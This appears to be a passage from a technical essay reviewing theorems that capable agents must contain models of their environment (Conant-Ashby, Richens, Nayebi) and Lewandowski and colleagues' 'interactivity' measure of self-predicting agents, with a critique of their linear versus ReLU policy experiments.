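Classical results show that a model of the environment and a belief about it are enough for an agent to act optimally, but they leave open whether an agent could do as well without them. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but their definition allowed trivial models. On an easy task, a regulator that always does the same thing would count as containing a model.

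*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a stronger theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025. The theorem concerns agents that see the full state of their environment and choose their actions without randomness. If such an agent's probability of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible for every goal in a rich enough family of multi-step tasks, the agent must contain a good estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

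In Nayebi's own results, the agent no longer has to see everything, and it can fail badly at some goals as long as its average shortfall over a set of test tasks is small. Nayebi proves these results by turning predictions into bets.

The box with the hidden bit illustrates this. Suppose the pattern on the Life grid has pressed reset once and then hold twice. In one history it read 1 1 0, and in the other 1 0 0. Both histories end with the same button and reading, but if the pattern presses hold again, the next reading, which it has to bet on, is a 1 with a probability of 82% in the first history and 18% in the second.

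If the predictor remembers the difference between the two histories, it wins 82% of its bets. If its memory is the same after both, and they are equally common, it wins only 50%. Confusing them one time in eight lowers its win rate by 4 percentage points on average, so an average shortfall below 4 points proves that it confuses them less often than that. Such a bet shows only which outcome is more likely, so recovering the 82% would take further bets at different odds.

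The tasks have to test the knowledge in question. Nayebi shows that an agent can achieve one-step goals without a model, as a thermostat does by only comparing the current temperature with a set point. Success cannot reveal hidden states that make no observable difference, like the switch in the box whose readings are fair coin tosses. Nayebi also proves that if two agents have minimal solutions to the same tasks, there is an exact translation between their internal states.

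Neither theorem, as Nayebi describes them, requires the model to include the agent. The estimate P(s′|s, a) takes the action as given, and the bets are about what follows a given series of actions. An agent could meet the conditions of both theorems and still be unable to predict which action it will take. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, the theorems are about models of the environment.

### An agent that observes only its own actions

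Lewandowski and colleagues did study an agent that predicts itself. They define the *interactivity* of an embedded automaton, an agent built on a patch of the world's cells, as

K(future) − K(future | past),

where "past" and "future" refer to the agent's own inputs and outputs, and the future covers a fixed number of steps. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour easy to describe. Three invented patterns show how the measure works over the next 1,000 outputs, leaving their inputs aside:

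| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | A few bits | A few bits | Near 0 |
| Outputs new coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | Near 0 |
| Replays 1,000 stored coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | About 1,000 bits |

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. The third pattern is a problem for this idea because it scores high on interactivity but never adapts.

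They also prove that an agent's capacity sets an upper limit on its interactivity, and that the best achievable interactivity grows in proportion to capacity. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all the behaviour in question. That is reasonable if the agent observes only its own actions, but the definition also counts inputs from outside. If a sensor keeps receiving the same random picture of a million pixels, a pattern of a hundred cells could have an interactivity of about a million bits while doing nothing.

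Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor that estimates a weighted sum of its future behaviour, with later steps counting less. One copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning over the next few steps. The experiments approximate interactivity as the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy. The pattern that replays its coin tosses would score near zero on this approximation once its predictor had learned the sequence, so the approximation measures continued learning better than the definition does.

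In the test, the agent had no environment. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent's policy, a neural network, computed the next action from the previous one. At every step, the agent simulated its next ten actions and how its predictor would learn from them. It then adjusted the policy to increase interactivity, took an action, and updated the predictor.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. A *deep linear* network multiplies its input by several matrices, so its output before rescaling is still a linear function of the input. A *ReLU* network also replaces negative numbers with zero between these multiplications, which lets it compute far more functions. The deep linear policy sustained its interactivity, and its actions followed a slowly changing wave. Adding layers increased its interactivity a lot, and widening them increased it slightly. The ReLU policy's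 interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

This doesn't show that linear networks are better at predicting themselves. The predictor was linear in both cases, which probably made a linear policy's actions easier for it to learn. Training also had to work backwards through ten simulated steps of up to four layers each, in effect a network up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability might partly explain the ReLU policy's failure. The score also doesn't reward accuracy itself, since an agent that already predicted all its actions perfectly would have nothing left to learn and would score zero.

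The experiment includes self-reference. Much like the contrary register, the policy searches for actions that the current predictor would get wrong, but only ones that the predictor could learn to predict. A predictor that stopped learning would therefore keep failing. Unlike the pattern on the grid, this agent can take any amount of time to simulate itself, because no world changes in the meantime.

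### Which parts of the theory remain untested

The belief-state experiments test the claim that good prediction requires keeping every distinction that affects any later forecast. They support the claim when the data come from machines with a few hidden states, but the evidence gets weaker as the data become more like ordinary text. The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues show that a bounded predictor can match an ideal mixture over a limited class of sources, but not that it can do so for all programs.

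Except in the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, the network's forecasts don't affect the process it predicts. The other experiments therefore don't test the results about reflective oracles, the grain of truth or forecasts that influence their own outcome. A simple test would be to connect a network's forecast to the register whose response falls steeply but without a jump. The network could settle near the one correct forecast, or it could swing back and forth around it because a small change in the forecast changes the register's response a lot.

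These experiments don't test observer localization either, because each network receives its record directly and never has to identify which inputs in a larger world are its own. One could test this on the Life grid with two sensors whose readings are identical at first, by giving a network a description of its own program and checking whether it can identify its own sensor before the readings differ.
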